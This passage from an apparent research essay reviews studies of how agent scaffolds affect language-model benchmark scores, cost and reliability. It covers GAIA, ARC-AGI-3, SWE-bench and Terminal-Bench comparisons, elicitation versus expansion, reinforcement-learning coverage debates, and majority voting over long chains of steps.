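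### Large gaps

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions for a general assistant that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. He registered his hypotheses and methods before collecting any data, which makes it harder to pick a flattering comparison afterwards. In each scaffold, each model made three attempts at each of 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2). One scaffold was the simple ReAct loop. Another had the model write a full plan and then carry it out. The third had the model act as a planner, an actor and a rater who reviewed progress.

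The largest gap was on Level 2, where Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the three roles. These figures leave out runs that hit a fault in Anthropic's interface, and counting those runs as failures cuts the gap from 28 points to 14. The gap reflects the scaffolds' tools as well as how they organised the work. ReAct had a web browser where the other two had a search tool, and it lacked their text editor. The two scaffolds with identical tools helped Opus about equally. Starace also switched off every model's reasoning mode to limit costs, so a written plan may have made up for thinking that the model would normally do itself.

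An even larger gap appeared on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, where the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard scaffold and 98.6% with another, the Provider Adapter, at the same reasoning setting. The standard scaffold carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

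| Reasoning effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard scaffold | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

GPT-6 Astra scored higher at the lowest reasoning setting with the adapter than at the highest without it, and cost less. On games it solved in both scaffolds, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens, presumably because a model that loses its reasoning has to work out much of the game again from its notes. OpenAI had already seen a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, when it turned on the same two settings, retained reasoning and compaction (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*,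 2026). With them on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

Scaffolds can also change which model scores higher. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 pairings of model and scaffold on each of three benchmarks of computer work. On 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 solved 57% and GPT-6 Astra solved 49% in a scaffold called OpenHands. In a leaner scaffold called Pi, Claude solved 30% and GPT-6 Astra solved 60%.

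The transcripts show that some failures came from simple defaults. Pi sets no time limit on shell commands, and 34 runs got stuck waiting for a final command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra set its own limits on most of its commands, so it needed a default less. OpenHands stops a run after several identical failed actions, which ended 55 runs. In 48 of them, the model Kimi K3 kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. One of those runs stopped before Kimi had written any code, although Kimi completed the same design in two other scaffolds.

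Two broader analyses also attribute much of the variation in agents' scores to scaffolds. *How good is your harness?* separates the effects of models and scaffolds on results from Terminal-Bench 2.0, an earlier set of command-line tasks, and finds that choosing the best scaffold gains about as much as choosing the best model. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which reports accuracy and cost for 18 models, usually in both a scaffold built for the benchmark and a general-purpose one. In the strongest cases, the specialised scaffold matched the general-purpose one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. They compare this with two years of progress in AI inference, which typically cuts the cost of a given level of performance tenfold each year.

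The 100-fold figure comes from curves that show the best accuracy available at each price in each scaffold, so the two points compared at equal accuracy can belong to different models. The gains are also relative to one general-purpose scaffold, and some specialised scaffolds may be fitted so closely to their benchmark that they would do badly elsewhere.

### Small gaps

Most of these comparisons don't show how much the score changes when the same scaffold is run again. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of real software issues, and, as a control, repeated runs with nothing changed. It divided the usable tasks into the 45 hardest, which would take a person more than an hour, and 447 others.

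On the hardest tasks, switching scaffolds typically changed the result, from pass to fail or the reverse, on 13% of tasks. Rerunning the same model in the same scaffold changed just as many, while switching models changed 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 tasks in three runs of Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. It edited mostly the same files in each scaffold, even though the scaffolds offer different tools.

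Four models attempted the larger set. Their scores with Claude Code and with mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines whose only tool is a shell, differed by 0.2 points on average. Liu and Han could rule out an average difference of more than 2 points, and a difference of more than 5 points for each model alone.

OpenCode produced the exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, an open model small enough to run locally, it scored 8 to 9 points below the other scaffolds on the larger set. Some responses reached OpenCode's length limit, and OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, didn't prompt the model to continue. Of the 34 runs that ended this way, 33 failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks, and did so in both runs. No scaffold was best across all the models.

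Other groups report similar results. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. The same model's scores differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, and only the 8-point difference came close to statistical significance. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes HarnessTax, a Berkeley study that tested seven models in three scaffolds with three attempts at each task. That study found differences of only a few points.

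### Why the results disagree

The gap between the best and worst scaffold depends heavily on how bad the worst one is. Liu and Han cite an earlier comparison in which five scaffolds around the same model differed by 27.4 points. In that study, one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, so a large gap may show only that someone connected a scaffold badly. Liu and Han tested widely used finished products, whose developers have had time to fix such problems. ARC Prize keeps its standard scaffold minimal so that it can compare models from different companies under the same conditions. Vats and Golev gave their three scaffolds nearly the same system prompt and the same four written guides, which removed some of the differences that users would meet in practice.

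How much a scaffold matters also depends on the task. When fixing a bug, a capable model can do nearly everything through a shell, and the files it edits record its progress. In ARC-AGI-3, much of what the model has learned about a game exists only in its reasoning, so it loses that progress if the scaffold discards the reasoning. Even for bug fixing, scaffolds matter more when context is limited. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes an experiment by Lewis on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks with a tight context window. Changing only how the scaffold managed the context raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72. The same change helped three other models.

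Reasoning mode may explain part of the large gap on GAIA. When Liu and Han turned reasoning off in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score on the hardest tasks fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but didn't fall in Claude Code or OpenCode. An elaborate scaffold may therefore partly replace a model's own reasoning, which would make scaffolds look more important in a study that turns reasoning off. The evidence is suggestive at best, since it comes from two runs of 45 tasks per setting.

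Luck can also create gaps, especially when researchers run each scaffold once and report the difference between the best and worst scores. If 13% of outcomes change between identical runs, about 6 of 45 tasks change. If each of the six is equally likely to change in either direction, two runs of the same scaffold would differ by about two tasks on average, or 4 points. With five equally good scaffolds, the best and worst would differ by about 9 points through luck alone. On the 63 tasks that Li and colleagues took from Terminal-Bench 4, that difference would be 7 or 8 points. Claude's 27-point gap is far too large for luck alone to explain, but much of GPT-6 Astra's 11-point gap may be due to chance.

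Scaffolds also affect token use and cost. Vats and Golev found that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, another scaffold, though the two programs may count tokens differently. In Liu and Han's study, the most expensive scaffold cost 3 to 4 times as much as the cheapest with GLM-5.3-Flash, but less than 10% more with Claude Opus 5.5 on the same tasks.

Part of the difference comes from the opening instructions and tool descriptions, which the scaffold resends at every step. They take up 16,600 tokens in Claude Code and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used more tokens overall because it needed 141 steps per task, compared with 104 for Claude Code.

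For someone with a fixed model and a good verifier, a saving like this can be as useful as a higher score because it allows more attempts at each task. Comparing single attempts would not show that gain.

### Do the effects shrink as models improve?

If better models need less help, then the strongest current models may have little to gain from scaffolds, and a halt in training would leave engineers with little to do. Some evidence points this way. Ramp, a company that sells finance software, tested coding models both in their makers' own scaffolds and in a generic one with only a shell. micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, compared the results with each model's score on a general index of intelligence:

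| Model | Intelligence index | Own scaffold | Generic scaffold | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |

These are the three largest and three smallest losses. Across all 13 models analyzed, stronger models tended to lose less, but the trend is only borderline significant (p = 0.051) and accounts for about 30% of the variation. GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have almost the same index score, yet one lost 9.8 points and the other 0.8.

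*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports similar results on a harder test, in which coding agents carry out a chain of requests on the same codebase, starting a new session for each. GLM-5.3-Flash did best in mini-SWE-agent, the simplest scaffold. In richer scaffolds, the share of chains it completed was up to 29 points lower, and with more tools it more often broke things that had worked before. The stronger models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, stayed within 5 points of their mini-SWE-agent scores in every scaffold except Pi.

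Starace had also predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. The prediction held within the Claude family on GAIA's easier questions. Excluding the runs with the interface fault, the gap between scaffolds was 25 points for Haiku, the smallest model, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus, the most capable of the three, gained the most from a better scaffold. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a gap of only 6 points on the harder questions, so a model's strength alone doesn't explain the pattern.

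The results from Li and colleagues don't support a simple trend either. This table gives the gap in points between each model's best and worst scaffolds on their three benchmarks. TUA-Bench covers general work in a terminal, and ALE-CLI covers professional tasks.

| Model | Best score on Terminal-Bench 4 | Gap, TUA-Bench | Gap, ALE-CLI | Gap, Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 5 | 9 | 11 |
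| Claude Opus 5 | 57% | 11 | 11 | 27 |
| GLM-5.3 | 43% | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 14 | 16 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10% | 11 | 10 | 6 |

The two strongest models on Terminal-Bench 4 have very different score gaps between scaffolds. DeepSeek has the smallest gap, but only because it solved almost nothing in any scaffold. A scaffold can't raise a score much when the model fails nearly every task or already solves nearly all of them, so the gap could grow and then shrink as models improve, even if the scaffold were equally useful throughout.

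Gundlach and colleagues convert each score p to its logit, log(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. In Liu and Han's larger set of tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95.1% in Claude Code and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent. On the logit scale, this 2-point difference is as large as a rise from 50% to 59%, and the model failed about 29% fewer tasks in Claude Code. The difference may be due to chance, but small gaps on a nearly solved benchmark are weak evidence that scaffolds no longer matter.

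These results suggest that as models improve, they need less help from scaffolds with some tasks but not with others. A strong model can edit files through a shell, so it gains little from a special editing tool. But it can't recover reasoning that the scaffold has deleted, or end a command that has blocked the program it runs in. GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models available, still gained 36 points on ARC-AGI-3 when the scaffold kept its reasoning. Better models may even gain more from keeping their reasoning, since it is more useful.

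### One model over many releases

The gap between today's scaffolds doesn't show how much better a future one could be. If a model M has been through scaffolds H₁ to Hₙ, the experiments measure

gap = max J(M, Hᵢ) − min J(M, Hᵢ),

but the room for improvement is

headroom = max over all H of J(M, H) − max J(M, Hᵢ).

The gap between tested scaffolds can be large even when there is no room left to improve, for instance if one scaffold is broken and another is already as good as a scaffold can be. The gap can also be small when there is a lot of room left. If a researcher had tested GPT-6 Astra only in scaffolds that discard its reasoning, and all of them had scored about 60%, the gap would have been close to zero, with more than 35 points still to gain. Gundlach and colleagues write that they don't have enough data over time to say how scaffolds have improved or how much room is left.

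Testing one fixed model with many versions of a scaffold addresses the question more directly. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B with 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent. They ran each release twice on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The releases span roughly half a year, during which the project merged about 20 changes a day.

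The releases solved 30.5% of tasks on average, with a range of 23% to 39% and no significant upward trend. One of the earliest releases scored highest. The average number of tokens per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest, and later releases sent longer instructions and took more turns. The share of tasks on which the agent produced any code change varied from 52% to 94% between releases. This is good evidence for the pessimists, because the developers easily changed the agent's behavior without steadily raising the share of tasks it solved.

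The experiment's limits may make the result look worse than it is. Ben Sghaier and colleagues stopped every run after ten minutes, which could penalise later releases for taking more turns. Swings of this size could also obscure a real rise of a few points. Much of the development had aims other than helping the agent solve more tasks. One large change translated the interface into other languages, and the project's automated tests checked only whether the code worked. Releases with more new features did tend to score higher, although they used more tokens.

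Liu and Han made a shorter comparison of the same kind with a much stronger model. They ran Claude Opus 5 in a September 2025 version of Claude Code and in one from a year later. On the 45 hardest tasks, it passed 34 in the old version and 35 or 36 in the new one, so a year of work on the scaffold made no measurable difference. The old version also cost less than half as much per task, partly because it left extended thinking off by default. The comparison could have missed a gain of several points, because it had so few tasks and only one run of the old version. Each task was also a single issue in a single codebase, so features such as memory between sessions were of little use.

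Both results fit the view that scaffolds for fixing ordinary bugs saturate early. They are weaker evidence of what sustained scaffolding work on a fixed model could achieve, because Alibaba and Anthropic kept releasing new models while they built these scaffolds and had to serve users who wanted much more than higher bug-fixing scores.

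## Whether scaffolds make new tasks solvable

Most of these scores are averages over single attempts, so they mix two kinds of gain. A better scaffold may help the model succeed more often on tasks it could already sometimes do, which Kim and colleagues call elicitation. It may also help the model solve tasks it never solved before, which they call expansion. Much of the dispute over saturation depends on how much of the gain is of each kind.

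Elicitation, which only makes success more frequent, can raise the score in the earlier ten-task example from 42% to at most 70%. If scaffolds do nothing else, the pessimists are right, and anyone can estimate the ceiling now by running the model many times. A scaffold that made the last three tasks solvable would raise the ceiling, and today's measurements give no upper limit on how often later scaffolds could do the same. An automated search can also build on new successes, even rare ones.

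Elicitation alone can still help a lot. In 2024 experiments by Brown and colleagues, repeated sampling more than tripled the share of SWE-bench Lite issues that one model solved. Those results are dated, since current models solve most such issues on the first attempt, but the gap between pass@1 and coverage still measures how much elicitation could add.

### An automated search, tested over many attempts

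Kim and colleagues used Meta-Harness, a system in which a coding agent, here Claude Opus 5, rewrites the scaffold around another model. In each of 20 rounds, the agent reads the code, scores and run records of earlier versions, looks for the causes of failures, and proposes up to two new versions. The winning scaffold is the version that does best on a separate set of validation tasks. Kim and colleagues then ran the original and winning scaffolds 64 or 128 times on every test task. For comparison, they also ran the original scaffold with a stronger system, either a larger model from the same family or the same model with more reasoning effort.

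Three of their benchmarks give the model a fixed input and ask for an answer. Symptom2Disease asks for a diagnosis from a description of symptoms, LawBench for the criminal charges in a case, and USPTO for the ingredients of a chemical reaction. The original scaffold showed the model a random selection of solved examples, while the optimised one picked out relevant material from the same pool. This table compares gpt-oss-20b in both scaffolds with the larger gpt-oss-120b in the original one:

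| Benchmark | Attempts | 20b, original | 20b, optimised | 120b, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom2Disease | 1 | 82.1% | 84.7% | 85.1% |
| Symptom2Disease | 64 | 95.8% | 94.8% | 95.8% |
| LawBench | 1 | 18.9% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| LawBench | 64 | 53% | 56% | 60% |
| USPTO | 1 | 6.3% | 9.6% | 16.9% |
| USPTO | 64 | 28% | 32% | 35% |

On LawBench, the optimised scaffold put the small model 16 points ahead of the large one with one attempt per task, but the large model had overtaken it by 11 attempts.

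Most of the small model's 25-point gain came from tasks it could already solve some of the time. In its original scaffold, it solved 53 of the 100 LawBench tasks at least once. In the new scaffold, it solved 49 of these and 7 others, and the 49 account for 21 of the 25 points. Elicitation could have added at most 34 points, by raising pass@1 from 19% to the original coverage of 53%. A single search achieved about 60% of that, which leaves less than 14 points for any later scaffold that only elicits.

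The seven new tasks together added 4.6 points to pass@1. The model had previously failed all 64 attempts at each, and now solved them about two times in three on average, which is too often to be luck. On USPTO the new scaffold also added seven tasks, but the model solved those less than 3% of the time, or once or twice in 64 attempts. Those additions could be chance, because a task the model nearly always fails may be solved in one set of 64 attempts and not in the next, whatever the scaffold. Three other USPTO tasks that had been solved before were not solved with the new scaffold.

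The larger model gained even less coverage. When Kim and colleagues optimised a scaffold for gpt-oss-120b, the model's pass@1 on LawBench rose from 28% to 39%, but its coverage fell from 60% to 59%.

Some of the elicitation was also specific to the benchmarks. When Kim and colleagues moved the small model's scaffold to three new classification benchmarks, with solved examples from each, coverage at 64 attempts was 6 to 11 points lower than with the original scaffold. The search had produced a rule that selected a prompt based on the number and length of the possible labels. For a set of bank customers' questions, the rule selected a prompt that allowed several labels, as LawBench does, although each question had exactly one.

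Answer formats can distort these comparisons too. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B scored below the much smaller Qwen3-8B under the usual exact-match scoring because it tended to answer in full sentences. Kim and colleagues switched to a scorer that accepts a correct answer inside a longer one. Under exact-match scoring, a scaffold could have gained points just by telling the model to be brief.

### Hard questions

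HotpotQA and AppWorld let the agent gather information as it works. On HotpotQA, it does this by searching for articles. With optimised scaffolds, Qwen3-8B beat Qwen3-32B on single attempts across all 300 HotpotQA questions, but the lead came from the easier ones. On the hard questions, Qwen3-8B's coverage after 128 attempts was 71% with the original scaffold and 71 to 73% with the optimised ones, compared with 78% for Qwen3-32B. None of the 40 scaffold versions from one optimisation search matched the larger model on hard questions at any number of attempts.

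Kim and colleagues then repeated the search with more hard questions. This raised the small model's pass@1 on hard questions from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost level with the larger model's 59.5%, but coverage stayed at 73%. Although the change in effect directed the search toward making new questions solvable, the gain came from more reliable answers to questions the model could already solve.

This is the study's best evidence for a ceiling, but it rests on few questions. The percentages are consistent with a set of 41 hard questions, so the difference between 73% and 78% is two questions. All 40 versions shared the same questions and the same runs of the larger model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

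The search also could not replace the search engine, which matches keywords, and each attempt allowed only two searches that returned up to seven passages each. Allowing 12 searches and 20 passages made no real difference to coverage over all the questions (87.2%, against 87.8% with the tighter limits). The agent evidently did not need more searches of the same kind, but a better search engine might have helped.

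Other results from the same study suggest that scaffolds can make new tasks solvable. With an optimised scaffold, gpt-oss-20b covered 89.0% of the HotpotQA questions in 128 attempts, while gpt-oss-120b with the original scaffold covered 85.3%. AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps, gives clearer evidence on hard tasks. Two separate scaffold searches raised the coverage of gpt-oss-120b at medium reasoning effort from 82.5% to 88.9% and 92.1%, which would be four and six more tasks in a set of 63 hard ones.

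The AppWorld result compares two ways of improving a fixed model, optimising its scaffold and raising its reasoning effort, and both made more hard tasks solvable. Kim and colleagues count the result as a shortfall, because the same model at high reasoning effort also reached 92.1% in the original scaffold and no optimised scaffold beat it. That seems the wrong way to judge saturation without better models, since anyone with a fixed model can raise its reasoning effort.

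Across repeated searches, the average gain over the original scaffold on HotpotQA, AppWorld and the classification tasks was smaller when models were allowed the largest number of attempts than when they were allowed one. The searches mostly found better ways to elicit abilities the models already had. But the agent running the searches was a far stronger model than the ones it improved, and no far stronger model would be available to do this for a frontier model.

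### What comes in from outside

The question that an agent failed in all 128 runs until its scaffold changed came from HotpotQA. It depends on who produced the film *Blow Out*, so the agent needed an article about the producer, George Litto. The original scaffold only rephrased the question in its second search. It never retrieved the article, and the agent reported that the producer was not mentioned. The optimised scaffold instead searched for the name it had just found. It retrieved the article in 125 of 128 attempts, and the agent then nearly always answered correctly.

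Qwen3-8B could already read the article. A model's output depends on its weights and the text in its context window, and a scaffold can change only the text. If the task is to classify a fixed passage, the scaffold can rearrange the text or add instructions and examples, but any other fact the answer needs must already be in the weights. If the agent can search, run programs or take other actions, the scaffold can add information that is in neither the task nor the weights. This probably explains why optimised scaffolds came closer to matching the stronger systems on HotpotQA and AppWorld than on the classification tasks.

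Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, prove a version of this claim. Suppose a task requires the m-bit output of a function whose values look random. A model without tools can only guess, and is right with probability 2^−m. A model that can call a program to compute the function gets the correct output every time it makes the call. For m = 100, no feasible number of guesses would give the model without tools a realistic chance of finding the output.

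Their second argument applies to more ordinary problems. A few dozen tokens of Python can check ten million numbers in a loop, but a model that checked them one by one in prose would overrun any context window. The problem statement may fully determine the answer, but the model can't find it without the result of a computation run elsewhere. Outside information therefore includes program output as well as facts from a search.

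Lin and Xu's experiment is less conclusive than their proof. They compared Qwen3-8B with a Python interpreter to the same model working in text alone, giving each 256 attempts at each of 512 difficult competition problems. Only the model with Python solved 15.4% of the problems, while only the text-only model solved another 1.8%. The model with Python led by about 9 points even on problems that depend mostly on abstract insight. But Lin and Xu had also trained it on 10,000 problems, and the text-only model in this comparison had no such training, so we can't attribute the whole gain to Python.

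Zhai and colleagues avoid that flaw, because one of their agents uses Qwen2.5-7B with no further training. Without a search tool, it solved almost none of 100 HotpotQA questions that compare two things, and with up to five searches it solved 82 of them within 64 attempts. Part of that gain may be an artefact, because many of these questions have only two possible answers, so 64 guesses should have solved some even without search. On questions where the second search depends on the first, the agent solved 77 of 100 with the tool, and a third search added less than 2 points. Search let the model solve many more questions, but further searches stopped helping once the agent had the two facts each question needs.

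Scaffolds can sometimes expand what a model does without giving it new information. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) distinguishes the individual skills a model may lack from the ability to combine them into a complete solution, which it may also lack. In tests on three small models, some could perform every step reliably but never produced the full sequence. Further training with rewards for complete solutions didn't help, because there were none to reward. Modest training on combined steps fixed this.

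Someone with a fixed model can't do that training, but a scaffold can supply the sequence through ordinary code that prompts the model for one step at a time. The George Litto case is partly an example of this, since the model could do each step once the scaffold ordered them correctly. But if the model lacks one of the skills and no tool can replace it, reordering the steps won't help.

### The same dispute about reinforcement learning

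Researchers have argued for longer over whether reinforcement learning expands what a model can do. In the kind they debate, a program checks each answer, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers that pass. This changes the weights, so a fixed model can't benefit from it. But researchers in this debate use the same measure, coverage over many attempts, and have found several ways to misread it.

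Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The trained models did better on single attempts, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about 9 points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, the success rate of single attempts on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

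Yue and colleagues concluded that this training elicits abilities a model already has and even narrows them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the claim about elicitation on a small scale. It examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training, and found that the untrained model solved every one within 64 attempts.

Several replies dispute how general the result is. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that a model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning, and that more attempts make this more likely. When they also required correct reasoning, the trained model outperformed the untrained one at every number of attempts up to 1,024. However, they used another model to judge the reasoning, and such judges make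 mistakes. Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky guesses by reading the untrained model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest school problems it could solve. For 24 of those problems, at least one answer had sound reasoning. Lucky guesses explain some of the result, but probably not all of it.

Another reply is that each side is right, but about different tasks. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained tiny models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so that they knew exactly what the models had seen. The first stage of training used problems with 2 to 10 operations, and reinforcement learning never increased coverage on those. When reinforcement learning used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, it increased coverage on these and on harder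 problems with up to 20. Training on problems that were far too hard didn't work as well, because a model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from.

Results for larger models are also mixed. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) usually found lower coverage at 1,024 attempts after training on mathematics. But on BoxNet, a reasoning task that the model rarely solved before this training, coverage rose from 34% to 51%.

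Tools may matter here as well. Zhai and colleagues trained their agent to search and then gave it 64 attempts at each question. On the 100 questions that needed two dependent searches, it solved five that the untrained agent never solved and failed one that the untrained agent had solved. On mathematics without tools, the gains and losses cancelled out. This pattern fits the idea that making new tasks solvable requires outside information, but a five-to-one split among six questions would arise by chance about a fifth of the time.

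Yue and colleagues did find that one kind of training, on worked solutions from a stronger model, clearly expanded coverage. The stronger model is a source of outside information, but frontier models have no stronger model to learn from.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to connecting this dispute with scaffolds. It tests how much of the gain from training can be reproduced by intervening in the untrained model's output as it is generated. On 120 competition problems, training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. Forcing the untrained model to begin with the word "Alright", as the trained model always did, raised it to 13.2%. A scaffold can make this change with one line of code, and it reproduced 35% of the gain from training.

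The rest was harder to get. Substituting the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models disagreed, about 4% of the time, recovered 90% of the gain. The combination also solved 67.5% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. But this method requires running the trained model alongside the untrained one, and simple rules for inserting reflective words such as "Wait" did not reproduce the effect. The untrained model could evidently carry out most of each solution if something else made a few decisions for it, but nobody had a scaffold rule that made them. Scaffolds may therefore fail to reach even the limit of what elicitation can achieve.

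### What a run of failures can establish

A task counts as newly solvable in these studies if the old system never solved it in a set number of attempts, such as 64 or 128. After 128 failures, we can be 95% confident only that the old system's success rate is below about 2.3%. A language model also gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability, so strictly speaking almost nothing is impossible for it. Qu therefore uses "effective" support to mean the solutions that turn up within a feasible number of attempts.

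Elicitation and expansion are therefore hard to tell apart. Suppose a better scaffold raises a task's success rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The chance of at least one success in 128 attempts rises from about 1% to 72%, so the task will usually count as newly solvable even though the model could already solve it on rare occasions. Cheng and colleagues prove that coverage at a fixed number of attempts can grow in this way without any new strategy. Elicitation and expansion are equally good for a user with a limited budget. But a forecaster can't predict where elicitation must end from a few hundred attempts, because the model can already solve some of the tasks that look impossible today.

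All-or-nothing scoring can also make a scaffold that elicits existing abilities look as if it adds new ones. In Hugging Face's *Don't Train the Model, Evolve the Harness* (2026), an automated search raised the share of whole tasks that a fixed open model completed on a legal benchmark from 0% to 5.0%. The share of individual criteria it met rose from 63.4% to 80.1%. If each task had 14 independent criteria, those rates alone would raise whole-task success from about 0.2% to 4.5%. The model could therefore have gone from completing no tasks to completing several without meeting any criterion that it was unable to meet before.

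The models in these experiments are also small or middling by current standards. The largest in the study by Kim and colleagues is gpt-oss-120b. A stronger model might make better use of what a scaffold brings in, or might already find it without help. The ARC-AGI-3 results hint at the first possibility, since changing two scaffold settings let GPT-5.6 Sol finish a game that no frontier model on the official leaderboard had finished. Many more attempts under the old settings would be needed to tell whether the model could not solve the game's later levels or was only very unlikely to.

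## Whether reliability can be built from unreliable steps

A model that solves a task in one run out of five can do the task but is too unreliable to work unsupervised. Reliability matters most on long tasks, where small error rates compound.

### The arithmetic of errors

Suppose a task has 100 steps, a single wrong step ruins it, and a model gets each step right 99% of the time. The model finishes the task with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%.

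A scaffold can run each step three times and keep the majority answer. If each copy errs with probability η, independently of the others, then at least two of them err with probability

3η² − 2η³.

For η = 0.01 this is about 0.03%. Each step now succeeds 99.97% of the time and the whole task 97% of the time, using three times the compute.

Now suppose that half the errors have a cause that every copy shares, such as the same false belief. On 0.5% of steps, all the copies give the same wrong answer, so voting can't correct it. However many copies the scaffold runs, the chance of finishing stays below 0.995^100, or about 61%.

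| Method | Success per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try | 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Best of three, independent errors | 99.97% | 97% | 74% |
| Best of three, half the errors shared | 99.49% | 60% | 0.6% |
| Unlimited votes, half the errors shared | 99.5% | 61% | 0.7% |

The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, worked out the formula for three copies in lectures that appeared in print in 1956. He was studying networks of simple switches, and he assumed that the switch that takes the majority could fail too. If it fails with probability ε, the error after voting is

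ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³),

so a network is never more reliable than its last switch. When ε is below 1/6, repeated voting holds the error near ε + 3ε². When ε is 1/6 or more, the output drifts towards a coin toss.

Voting is easier to do reliably in a scaffold, because ordinary code counts the votes and almost never miscounts. With ε at zero, voting helps whenever each copy is right more than half the time. The scaffold can also pass a single result to the next step, so the total work only triples, whereas von Neumann's first construction roughly tripled the number of parts with every extra step in the chain, which he called impractical. But code can count votes only if it can check whether two answers agree. If a model has to judge that, the counting is subject to error too.

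### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting on a far longer chain of steps. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1). Reasoning models that wrote out the whole solution in one go could handle five or six disks but failed almost every time with more.

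The scaffold makes separate calls for every move. The model sees the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. The scaffold keeps sampling until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and only one wrong answer competes, the right one wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

The lead k that a task needs grows only with the logarithm of its length. A model that is right 99% of the time needs a lead of two votes for a 95% chance of finishing 100 steps, and a lead of four for a million. If one call costs c and the task has s steps, the total cost is about

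c × s × k / (2p − 1),

which grows in proportion to s ln s. Meyerson and colleagues ran the puzzle with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that got roughly one move in a thousand wrong, and a lead of three. It made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Without voting, the chance of that would have been practically zero.

They present this as an alternative to relying on continually improving models. It works under three conditions. The model must give the right answer to each step more often than any single wrong answer. Errors must be independent enough for repeated samples to expose them. And someone must know how to split the task into small steps with answers that code can compare. Larger steps quickly become unaffordable because whole sequences of moves then have to match, which makes the cost grow exponentially with the number of moves per call.

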